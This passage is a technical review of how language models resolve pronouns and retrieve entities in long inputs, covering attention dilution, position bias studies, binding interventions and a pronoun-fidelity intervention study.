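This experiment tests dilution and competition together, because the researchers drew the additional items from the same distribution, so larger sets contained more items close to the maximum. They then tried an adaptive temperature, which sharpens a head's attention when it is spread too widely. At 1,024 items, this raised accuracy only to 57.7%. The correction may have been too weak, but sharpening also can't help if the wrong item already has the highest score.

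### How a model can avoid dilution

An attention head can learn to widen the margins between its scores. It computes each score by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, and *Sessa* points out that scaling both by a factor c multiplies every score by c². A factor of 1.39 would raise the margin for "Ines" from 5 to 9.6, enough to keep a 0.60 share of the attention among 10,000 tokens.

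The same change would raise the antecedent's 1-unit lead over a rival to 1.9 units, and its share of their combined attention from 0.73 to 0.87. But if the rival were ahead by 1 unit, the antecedent's share would fall from 0.27 to 0.13. Sharpening therefore counteracts dilution in general, but it helps against a rival only when the head already scores the antecedent higher.

Several of a model's heads can also pass on information about Ines, so a share of 0.13 in one head does not mean the model will be right 13% of the time. Contributions from unrelated filler may partly cancel when the head averages them, and later layers may make little use of what remains.

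A model can also resolve a pronoun using a more recent mention of the same person. If it has connected one "she" with Ines, it can use that pronoun to resolve the next "she" instead of relying on the distant name. Since most pronouns have a close antecedent, a chain of short links could cover a whole chapter. However, one wrong link could lead the model to misinterpret the pronouns that follow.

### Lost in the Middle

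The best-known evidence for position effects comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system chose the others, which were the most relevant passages that didn't contain the answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and repeated this for 2,655 questions.

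Accuracy was usually highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower at its worst position than at its best. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst accuracy was below the 56.1% it achieved without any passages. With only the answer passage, its accuracy was 88.3%.

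A second task used nearly no natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a requested identifier. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% accuracy with 300 pairs when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. Placing the requested identifier before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%.

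Repeating the request probably helped because a decoder-only model processes each pair before it reaches a request at the end. Pronouns create a similar difficulty because the model processes "Ines" before it reaches a later "She" that refers to her. On the Wikipedia questions, however, putting the question first as well as last made little difference.

These experiments don't isolate length, because Liu and colleagues made the inputs longer by adding competing passages or pairs. They held length fixed when they moved the answer, so the differences between positions are better evidence. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and not all of them showed the U-shape. Llama-2-7B was biased only toward recent text, while the 13B and 70B versions showed the U. Flan-UL2, which has a bidirectional encoder, varied in performance by only 1.9 points across positions for inputs within its training length.

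### Why the beginning and end have an advantage

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the effect to causal masking, the left-to-right attention of decoder-only models. If three tokens divide their attention equally among everything available to them, the third is an even mixture of all three after one layer. In the next layer it mixes in the second token, which already contains half of the first, so the original tokens contribute 61%, 28% and 11% to the third. The first token gains influence at every layer because the other tokens also carry information from it.

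Wu and colleagues proved that, in a network with only attention layers, this process continues until the first token dominates completely. Position encodings, which represent each token's position, counteract this. Many lower the scores of distant tokens, which favours recent text.

These two forces don't always produce a U-shaped curve. If the encoding lowers the score by a fixed amount a per token of distance, the calculated influence forms a hump that peaks about t/(e^a − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers. With ten layers and a = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back.

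In the experiments, small attention-only networks had to retrieve the label of one of eight items, each a list of numbers. A U-shaped position effect appeared only when the answers in the training data were always first or last, not when they were spread evenly.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) makes the theory more realistic by including the residual stream. The residual stream preserves much of each token's own content, so the first token's influence doesn't have to dominate. The researchers also measured how strongly each token in ordinary text influenced next-word predictions in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters.

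The influence profiles were broad and often U-shaped. The average mismatch between theory and measurement, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, fell from 0.62 for attention alone to 0.09. But Herasimchyk and colleagues did not test whether tokens with little influence cause wrong answers, and leave that question to future work.

Most of their measurements used texts of only 256 tokens, so position may have an effect even within a single page. In pronoun tests with a fixed layout, such as RUFF, the opening position may therefore give the correct pronoun an advantage.

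Researchers disagree about how much training contributes to the U-shaped position effect. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U exists before training begins. In the first 100 training steps of Qwen2-0.5B, the valley in the middle became deeper relative to the end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U to the demands of the training tasks. Tasks that require distant information favour the beginning, tasks that mostly require recent information favour the end, and training on both produces the U.

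These accounts may be compatible, since architecture could create a tendency that training strengthens or weakens. Training can weaken it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could come from any part of a long input largely removed the loss in the middle.

Architecture can also change how accuracy varies with position. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that attends in both directions. In inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, the model answered every question correctly wherever the information appeared. In longer inputs, it did better the closer the information was to the answer, with no advantage for the beginning. This fits the idea that causal masking helps early tokens, but the evidence comes from one model and 30 questions per position.

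### Position effects in newer models

The U-shaped pattern was already less consistent in 2024 and 2025. *HELMET* (2024) tested models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they favored recent text and often did better with information in the middle than at the beginning. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found that the U faded once the input filled more than half of a model's context window, after which accuracy depended mainly on how close the information was to the end. Both tested fact retrieval. With pronouns, a preference for recent text might lead a model to copy the latest pronoun, whoever it refers to.

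*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test with newer models. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still had a slightly U-shaped accuracy curve. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Letting the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made their accuracy more even across positions.

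This is a large improvement on the 20-point gap from 2023, but the newer test was probably easier. Li and colleagues chose the distractor documents at random, whereas Liu and colleagues used the most relevant ones they could find. Better models and less relevant distractors could both have narrowed the gap.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that competing text made a very large difference. They placed a maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long input and surrounded it with one of three kinds of filler: ordinary prose, similar maths problems with worked solutions, or similar problems without solutions. They tested nine models with 50 problems per condition and inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

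With 64,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash was right 96% of the time when the target problem was at the end and 8% when it was in the middle. With ordinary prose of the same length, it did 2 points better in the middle than at the end. Length and position were the same in both tests, so the similar problems must have caused nearly all of the loss. With prose, two other models also stayed within 4 points at every length, but Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens.

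The wrong answers support the same conclusion. In the first five models tested, 76% of the errors made when the target was in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Dilution alone wouldn't explain why a model so often gives another problem's answer. But rivalry doesn't fully explain the errors either, because the same rival problems did little harm when the target was at the end.

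Four newer models handled solved problems better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their end accuracy at 64,000 tokens, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. With unsolved problems, all four lost 16 to 56 points. Unsolved problems are unusually strong rivals because each looks like something the model should answer. Three of the four models use sparse attention, in which heads attend to only part of the input, so the dispersion theorem does not directly apply to them.

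### Making the input longer without changing the task

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all competing information. They split short problems in simple addition, school maths, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question, then inserted material between the two.

With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. A model can evidently copy information from a long input and still fail to use it, which limits what needle-in-a-haystack tests (finding one planted sentence in a long text) can show.

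Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the distraction but did not remove the loss. The spaces still compete for attention, so dilution could have been responsible. In the most informative version, the researchers masked the inserted tokens so no head could attend to them. The model could attend to exactly the same words as in the short problem, and only their distance had changed.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap → 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no gap → 30,000 masked tokens |
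|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because the masked tokens receive no attention. Llama did no better on addition with masked tokens than with blank spaces, and it did much worse on programming. The most likely cause is that the model saw too few examples during training of related words so far apart. Masking itself might also hurt performance, since models don't normally encounter thousands of empty positions in a row.

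Accuracy fell even when the evidence and the question were side by side. Du, Tian and colleagues put the blank spaces before both and measured losses of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Dilution by the spaces could again explain the losses, as could the unusually late positions of the evidence and question.

Larger closed models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, while Gemini gained 6. Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its published figures for addition and programming are identical, so its results may contain a mistake. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers could not use masking on them.

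Even a gap of 3,750 masked tokens, which is longer than a whole LitBank excerpt, lowered the two small models' accuracy by 2 to 11 points. If the same weakness affects pronouns, it should rarely matter in ordinary text, since few pronouns have an antecedent that far back.

A researcher could test this directly by inserting masked tokens just before "She sealed all three sheets in plastic" and asking a model who sealed them, then repeating the test with Marta changed to a man. The masked tokens would add distance without dilution, and making Marta a man would leave Ines as the only woman. If accuracy fell equally in both versions, distance would be the more likely cause. If it fell much more with two women, distance would be making it harder to choose between them.

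## Interventions on how models retrieve one entity among many

Researchers can study how a model finds one person among several by changing its internal state while it processes a text and checking whether its answer changes. Long-input tests record the model's answers but don't show this process. Most intervention experiments use lists of people and things, not pronouns.

### Binding and interchange interventions

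Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", it needs some internal link between Ann and pie, which researchers call binding. The model can't have learned this link in training, because the example is made up, so the link must be somewhere in the state the model builds as it processes the text.

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a model's internal state contains. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies part of the state from one run into the other, and lets that run continue. For example, given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model might work out that pie is in the second pair and then retrieve the second person. To test this, we could reverse the pairs in another text: "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" Just before the answer, the state should now indicate the first pair. If we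 copy it into the original run, the model should answer "Pete". If the state instead indicates "whoever loves pie", the answer should still be "Ann".

Interventions give stronger evidence than finding information in a model's state, because a model may not use everything its state contains. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that when Qwen3-32B processes a description of one character, its state also contains the previous character's traits. But the model doesn't seem to use this extra copy to answer questions such as who the tall person is.

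In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and gives Bob and Thailand another. They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the two countries' labels inside LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the people's labels, so that each person matched the original country again, accuracy returned to at least 97%.

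*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) and *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) found evidence that models retrieve an item by its place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which tested lists of up to 20 groups, points out that this evidence was strong for lists of two or three groups, but that place alone predicted models' behaviour poorly for lists of seven.

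### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks. Each task has a list of groups of two or three items, followed by a question about one group.

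They considered three ways in which a model might retrieve the answer:

- **By place:** the state indicates which group the question is about, such as the second, and the model retrieves the answer from that group. They call this the positional mechanism.
- **By the bound item:** the state contains the word in the question, such as "Ann", and the model retrieves whatever the text links with Ann. This is the lexical mechanism.
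- **By a direct pointer:** the state points to the answer's location in the text without yet containing the answer itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers needed two texts that would make them disagree.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
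| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

They copied the state at the last token of the second text into the same position in the original run. The model's answer then depends on which part of the copied state it uses.

| What the model uses from the copied state | What it finds in the original text | Answer |
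|---|---|---|
| The place, "second group" | Joe loves jam | Jam |
| The item, "Ann" | Ann loves ale | Ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | "Pie", now in group 3 | Pie |
| Nothing | Tim loves tea | Tea |

A left-to-right model needs something like the pointer when the answer comes before the word that the question repeats. In "Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the state at "Ann" can't contain "pie" because the model hasn't processed that word yet, so the model can't find Ann by searching for a token that carries "pie". But the state at "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can retrieve when it reaches "pie" in the question. Consistent with this, models relied more on the pointer when the answer came first in its group, and more on the bound item when the answer came last.

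An answer of "pie" in the example could also mean that the copied state already contained the word. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original text. Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod" after the intervention, but it did when they copied the state from the next layer instead. The earlier state evidently contained a pointer that works only if the text includes the word.

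*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examines how attention heads match tokens and separates a signal for order from a signal for the word in the question.

### The weak middle of the list

In lists of 20 groups, retrieval by place controlled the models' answers at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the others followed the bound item or the pointer. Answers that matched none of these three signals tended to come from groups near the one the place signal indicated.

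The pattern was similar across the nine models. The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on every list length from 3 to 20 groups, and in both models the place signal for middle groups became less effective as the list grew. A simple classifier could easily identify the first and last groups from a model's internal states, but the states for middle groups overlapped.

The 20% figure comes from an intervention that makes the three ways of retrieving an answer compete, so it is not an accuracy score. In unaltered text, the three support each other. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made place agree with either the pointer or the bound item, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that the agreeing pair indicated. A model can therefore have a weak place signal in the middle of a list and still answer correctly.

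It is less clear whether a model's ordinary mistakes also fall on neighbouring groups. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found that when seven models made mistakes without intervention, they gave a neighbour's answer no more often than chance. However, the prompts had 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have changed the pattern.

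The format of the prompt may matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected predictions about other boxes, and there were signs of a similar spread to nearby positions. The spread nearly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

### A formula that combines all three

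Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple formula to predict which answer a model would choose after an intervention. The support for the answer in group i is

w_place × N(i; p, σ²) + w_item × [i = a] + w_pointer × [i = b]

Here p, a and b are the groups indicated by the place, the bound item and the pointer, respectively. Each bracketed term equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the item and the pointer each support only one group. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the place also gives some support to nearby groups. The three weights w set how strong each signal is, and those for the item and the pointer can vary with the group they indicate. A softmax turns the support for all the groups into probabilities.

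The spread of the bell curve, σ, also varies along the list, from small at the beginning to larger in the middle and smaller again towards the end. If σ is half a group, a neighbouring group gets 14% as much place support as the correct one. If σ is two groups, the neighbour gets 88%, so place barely distinguishes the two.

The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers on the music task. They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, a and b, averaged the resulting probabilities, and used 70% of the combinations to fit the weights and the spread. They then compared the formula's predictions with the model's average probabilities on combinations left out of the fitting. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical.

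| Version of the formula | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Place with a spread, item and pointer | 0.95 |
| Place without a spread, item and pointer | 0.85 |
| Place with a spread only | 0.76 |
| Item and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Place without a spread only | 0.44 |

The paper describes its top result as 95% agreement, but this does not mean the formula predicted 95% of individual answers correctly. Giving every group the same probability already scores 0.50. The more useful result is that a precise place signal alone did worse than this baseline, while adding the spread and the other two signals brought the predictions close to the model's behaviour. The full formula also scored 0.92 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks.

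### More entities or more tokens?

A longer list has more candidates and more tokens, so a weaker place signal could come from interference between groups or from the extra length, which would also dilute attention.

To separate the effect of length from that of the number of groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups until each was as long as a list of 20. They used filler phrases such as "this is a known fact", which don't introduce anything to keep track of. The results stayed close to those for unpadded lists with the same number of groups. If length were responsible, all the padded lists should have produced the same pattern as the list of 20.

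This supports interference over dilution as the reason position becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. But a list of 20 groups is probably only about 200 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about long documents. It also measured which signals the model used, not how often it answered correctly.

In another experiment, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups in the boxes task, which lengthened the input to about 10,000 tokens. Gemma-2-2B's behaviour changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With the most filler, however, retrieval by the bound item weakened, and the place signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination could help explain why models use information in the middle of long inputs less well, as *Lost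 in the Middle* reported.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured accuracy directly and found that filler could lower it sharply in much shorter texts. In each prompt, they assigned a task to each of several entities, added unrelated filler, then asked for one entity's task. With eight entities, the median accuracy of eight open models fell from 54% without filler to 20% with 256 tokens of it.

Even with only one entity, adding 256 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by a median of about 14% across twelve models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The loss was under 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but over 50% for Pythia-410M. Interference between entities can't explain this loss, but either dilution or the greater distance between the entity and the question could.

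The two studies are compatible. The number of groups can determine how well a model distinguishes places in a list, while filler text makes the whole list harder to use. The studies also placed the filler differently. Ravulapalli and Chadha put all of it between the list and the question, which moved every entity further from the question.

### Other models and richer texts

The balance between the three ways of retrieving an answer depends partly on a model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the interventions on 22 open models with lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of the models used the same kind of position encoding in every layer, and nine varied it between layers. Retrieval by place was the most common of the three ways in all thirteen and in none of the nine. Among answers that matched one of the three, it accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in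 Gemma-4-2B.

Real texts also say more than one thing about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages of several sentences that stated, for example, where each person came from and where they now lived. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the state at each place name contained two numbers, one for the order of the person and one for the order of the type of fact. Changing only the person's number made the model favour the same fact about the next person, while changing only the other number made it favour a different fact about the same person.

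The strongest models may bind entities in ways that these studies have not examined. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. To answer "drinks", a model has to link each object with two people who do different things. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 struggled with such questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them.

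### What a pronoun gives the model to search with

The word "pie" in the question "Who loves pie?" appears exactly once in the list. All three ways of retrieving the answer depend on this word, because the model uses it to find the right place, the bound item or the pointer. On the boxes task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the corresponding word in the question and the token after it, and accuracy fell from 98% to 8%.

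"She" is a much weaker clue, since its gender and number fit both women in the archive passage. The model may also favour whichever woman is more prominent at that point in the text, but she isn't always the right one. Retrieval by the bound item should therefore help less. Place and pointers should help less too, because "she" doesn't identify one earlier group from which to get them. This is an inference, since none of these list experiments used a pronoun as the clue.

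An experiment with similar labels gives it some indirect support. Enouen and Galhotra compared 665-million-parameter models that differed in attention and position encoding. The models read texts of about 16,000 tokens that linked four labels to different numbers, and had to give the number for one label. Each label was four words long.

| Model | Relative use of place | Accuracy when labels share no words | Accuracy when labels share two words |
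|---|---|---|---|
| All layers attend to the whole text and encode position | 0.30 | 97.0% | 84.6% |
| Half the layers attend only to nearby text; all encode position | 0.40 | 92.6% | 75.4% |
| Half the layers attend only to nearby text; only these encode position | 0.14 | 88.2% | 57.4% |

Relative use of place, measured on the boxes task, is the number of answers retrieved by place divided by the number retrieved by the bound item or pointer. The model that used place least had the most trouble with similar labels, which Enouen and Galhotra attribute to its greater reliance on content. Restricting attention to nearby text probably contributed, since the middle model also lost accuracy despite using place more. Two women who both match "she" may cause similar trouble, although "she" fits both women completely and the similar labels share only two of their four words.

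The rest of the sentence can supply some of the missing information, as it does in the archive passage. Most pronouns also have an antecedent only a few mentions back, so poor retrieval from the middle of a long list may rarely affect them.

Researchers could test the inference with a list of what 20 people love, in which Ann is the only woman. They could vary Ann's position in the list and ask either "What does Ann love?" or "What does she love?" Both questions have the same answer, so lower accuracy with "she" would indicate that the pronoun is a weaker clue. An interchange intervention could then show whether the model relied more on list position when the question used "she".

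The closest evidence about pronouns comes from *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), which mainly studied how Qwen3-1.7B continued sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". One attention head linked "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Heads in a later layer attended to the people the next pronoun could refer to, and intervening on these heads changed the probability of "them".

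These results show that a model can use links between pronouns and people within a sentence, but not how the head finds the right person. In the example, gender alone is enough to link "he" to John, and Mary is the closest woman to "her". Dang and colleagues also didn't test whether the model used place, the bound item or a pointer.

Trinley and colleagues apply interchange interventions to pronoun fidelity, but in that task the sentence to be completed mentions the person again with a distinctive word such as "accountant", which the model can use to find the pronoun it must produce.

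## Interventions on pronoun copying and the suppression of distractors

A model that uses the taxpayer's pronoun for the accountant may have copied the most recent pronoun, failed to link the accountant with "her", or failed to suppress the taxpayer's "their". Trinley and colleagues changed models' internal states while they processed RUFF items to see which of these processes affect the answer. Older research on GPT-2 examined suppression with names instead of pronouns.

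### Three hypotheses and the texts that separate them

One item uses "they" for a technician, then "she" for a customer. The model has to fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." It will answer "they" if it has bound that pronoun to the technician, and "she" if it copies the latest pronoun. If it ignores the text and uses its default pronoun for technicians, it will usually answer "he". Trinley and colleagues call this last possibility a stereotype.

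The paper tests these hypotheses with interchange interventions, which copy activations from a source text into a base text. It uses three datasets of 14,400 text pairs each. In each dataset, two hypotheses predict the same pronoun for the source text and the third predicts a different one. The table gives the predictions for the paper's examples, in the order binding, recency, stereotype.

| Hypothesis that stands apart | Base text | Source text |
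|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | they, she, he | she, she, he |
| Recency | they, she, he | he, she, he |
| Binding | they, he, he | she, he, he |

### How Distributed Alignment Search works

Copying the whole state would also transfer information unrelated to the hypothesis. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) searches for a smaller part of the state that carries one kind of information. This part need not be a single number, because models often spread information over many numbers.

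Suppose a model's state had only two numbers, (5, 1) for the base text and (2, 6) for the source, and the model stored the latest pronoun in the difference between them. Copying the first number from the source into the base would give (2, 1), whose difference of 1 matches neither text. We can also describe each state by its sum and difference, which are 6 and 4 for the base and 8 and −4 for the source. Replacing only the base's difference with the source's gives a sum of 6 and a difference of −4, or (1, 5). This state has the source's information about the pronoun and keeps the rest of the base.

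Apart from scaling, switching to sums and differences rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A real state has thousands of numbers, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns one. It rotates both states, swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the model tends to give the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts. The version Trinley and colleagues used also learns how many coordinates to swap. Researchers call the swapped directions a causal subspace because changing them changes the answer. The score is the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the predicted pronoun after the swap.

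The search is trained to find directions that produce the predicted pronoun, so a high score shows that these directions can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

### All three are present, and recency is the most distinct

Trinley and colleagues ran the search on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In a first pass through every second layer, they found a subspace for each hypothesis in every model. The best scores were 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. Guessing among three pronouns would score 0.33. Neither binding nor recency always scored highest, and stereotype had the highest score in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-13B.

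To find out whether these were three separate subspaces, the researchers froze each rotation and tested it on all three datasets. The table compares the recency rotation with the better of the other two.

| Model | Recency set apart: recency rotation | Recency set apart: best other | Stereotype set apart: recency rotation | Stereotype set apart: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
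| OLMo-2-1B | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

In all six models, the recency rotation did best on the dataset that isolates recency and worst on the one that isolates stereotype. The binding and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, so they may identify largely the same subspace. The binding rotation was not the best in any model on the dataset that isolates binding. The evidence for a separate binding mechanism is therefore weaker than the evidence for a separate recency mechanism.

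The choice of texts also limits how the scores can be interpreted. In all three published examples, the base and source texts have the same latest pronoun and the same stereotype, and differ only in the technician's own pronoun. If the other pairs follow this pattern, a high recency score means that the swap made the model answer with the latest pronoun. But the base text already contained that pronoun, so the swap may not have carried it over from the source. It might, for instance, have removed whatever was suppressing recency copying.

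It is also unclear whether the three mechanisms are in different layers. All three were easiest to find at layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper is inconsistent about which layers they are in for OLMo-2-7B.

### What a similarity of 0.995 means

Trinley and colleagues next asked how the three mechanisms combine. They adapted the formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had used for lists. If binding predicts pronoun g, recency predicts r and stereotype predicts s, the support for pronoun a is

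w_binding × [a = g] + w_recency(r) × [a = r] + w_stereotype(s) × [a = s]

As in the list formula, each bracket is 1 or 0 and a softmax gives the probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights to the probabilities that ten models produced after interventions on the whole state, without a learned rotation. They measured the match with Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

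The formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995. These scores measure how similar its probabilities are to the model's, although the paper describes them as predicting 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. A formula can score highly even when its most probable pronoun differs from the model's. If the model gives "he" 55%, "she" 40% and "they" 5%, and the formula gives "he" 40%, "she" 55% and "they" 5%, the similarity is 0.98. Giving all three pronouns equal probability would score 0.83 against a model that gives one pronoun 80% and the others 10% each.

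Simpler versions of the formula also scored high.

| Model | All three | Without binding | Stereotype only | Recency only | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.889 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.884 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
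| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.864 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal and that binding adds little. Removing binding never lowered the score by more than 0.024, so the formula works almost as well without it. But the comparison is uneven because binding has a single weight, while recency and stereotype each have one weight per pronoun, which lets them capture a model's general bias toward "he" or "they". In OLMo-2-1B, the stereotype is always "he", so the stereotype term is a fixed bonus for "he", and that term alone scored 0.991.

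The models' ordinary answers also suggest that binding matters more than this. With one distractor, Gemma-2-9B was right on 81% of the items where the answer was "they". Copying the latest pronoun always gives the wrong answer on these items, and Gemma's context-free choice was "he" or "she" for every occupation, so neither explains the result. A general bias toward "they" doesn't explain it either, because the model was also right on 89% of the "he" items and 71% of the "she" items. It must have used the link between the person and the pronoun, or something that does the same job. The formula may therefore describe the altered runs well but understate the role of binding in unaltered text.

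### Two routes for copying a pronoun

The subspaces don't show which components carry the pronoun to the end of the text. Trinley and colleagues expected attention heads to do this by two routes. A concept-level route would retrieve a person and a pronoun as a unit, which could support both binding and stereotype. A token-level route would repeat a word from the text, which would support recency copying.

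To find the heads, they wrote two versions of each text, swapping the order of the first two sentences. They copied one head's output at the last token from one version into the other and measured how much this raised the probability of a chosen pronoun. They then took 50 new texts for each route and set the highest-ranked heads to zero, adding one head at a time. The table gives the number of heads removed and the accuracy before and after.

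| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

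For two token-level results, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the differences printed in the paper don't match these before-and-after scores.

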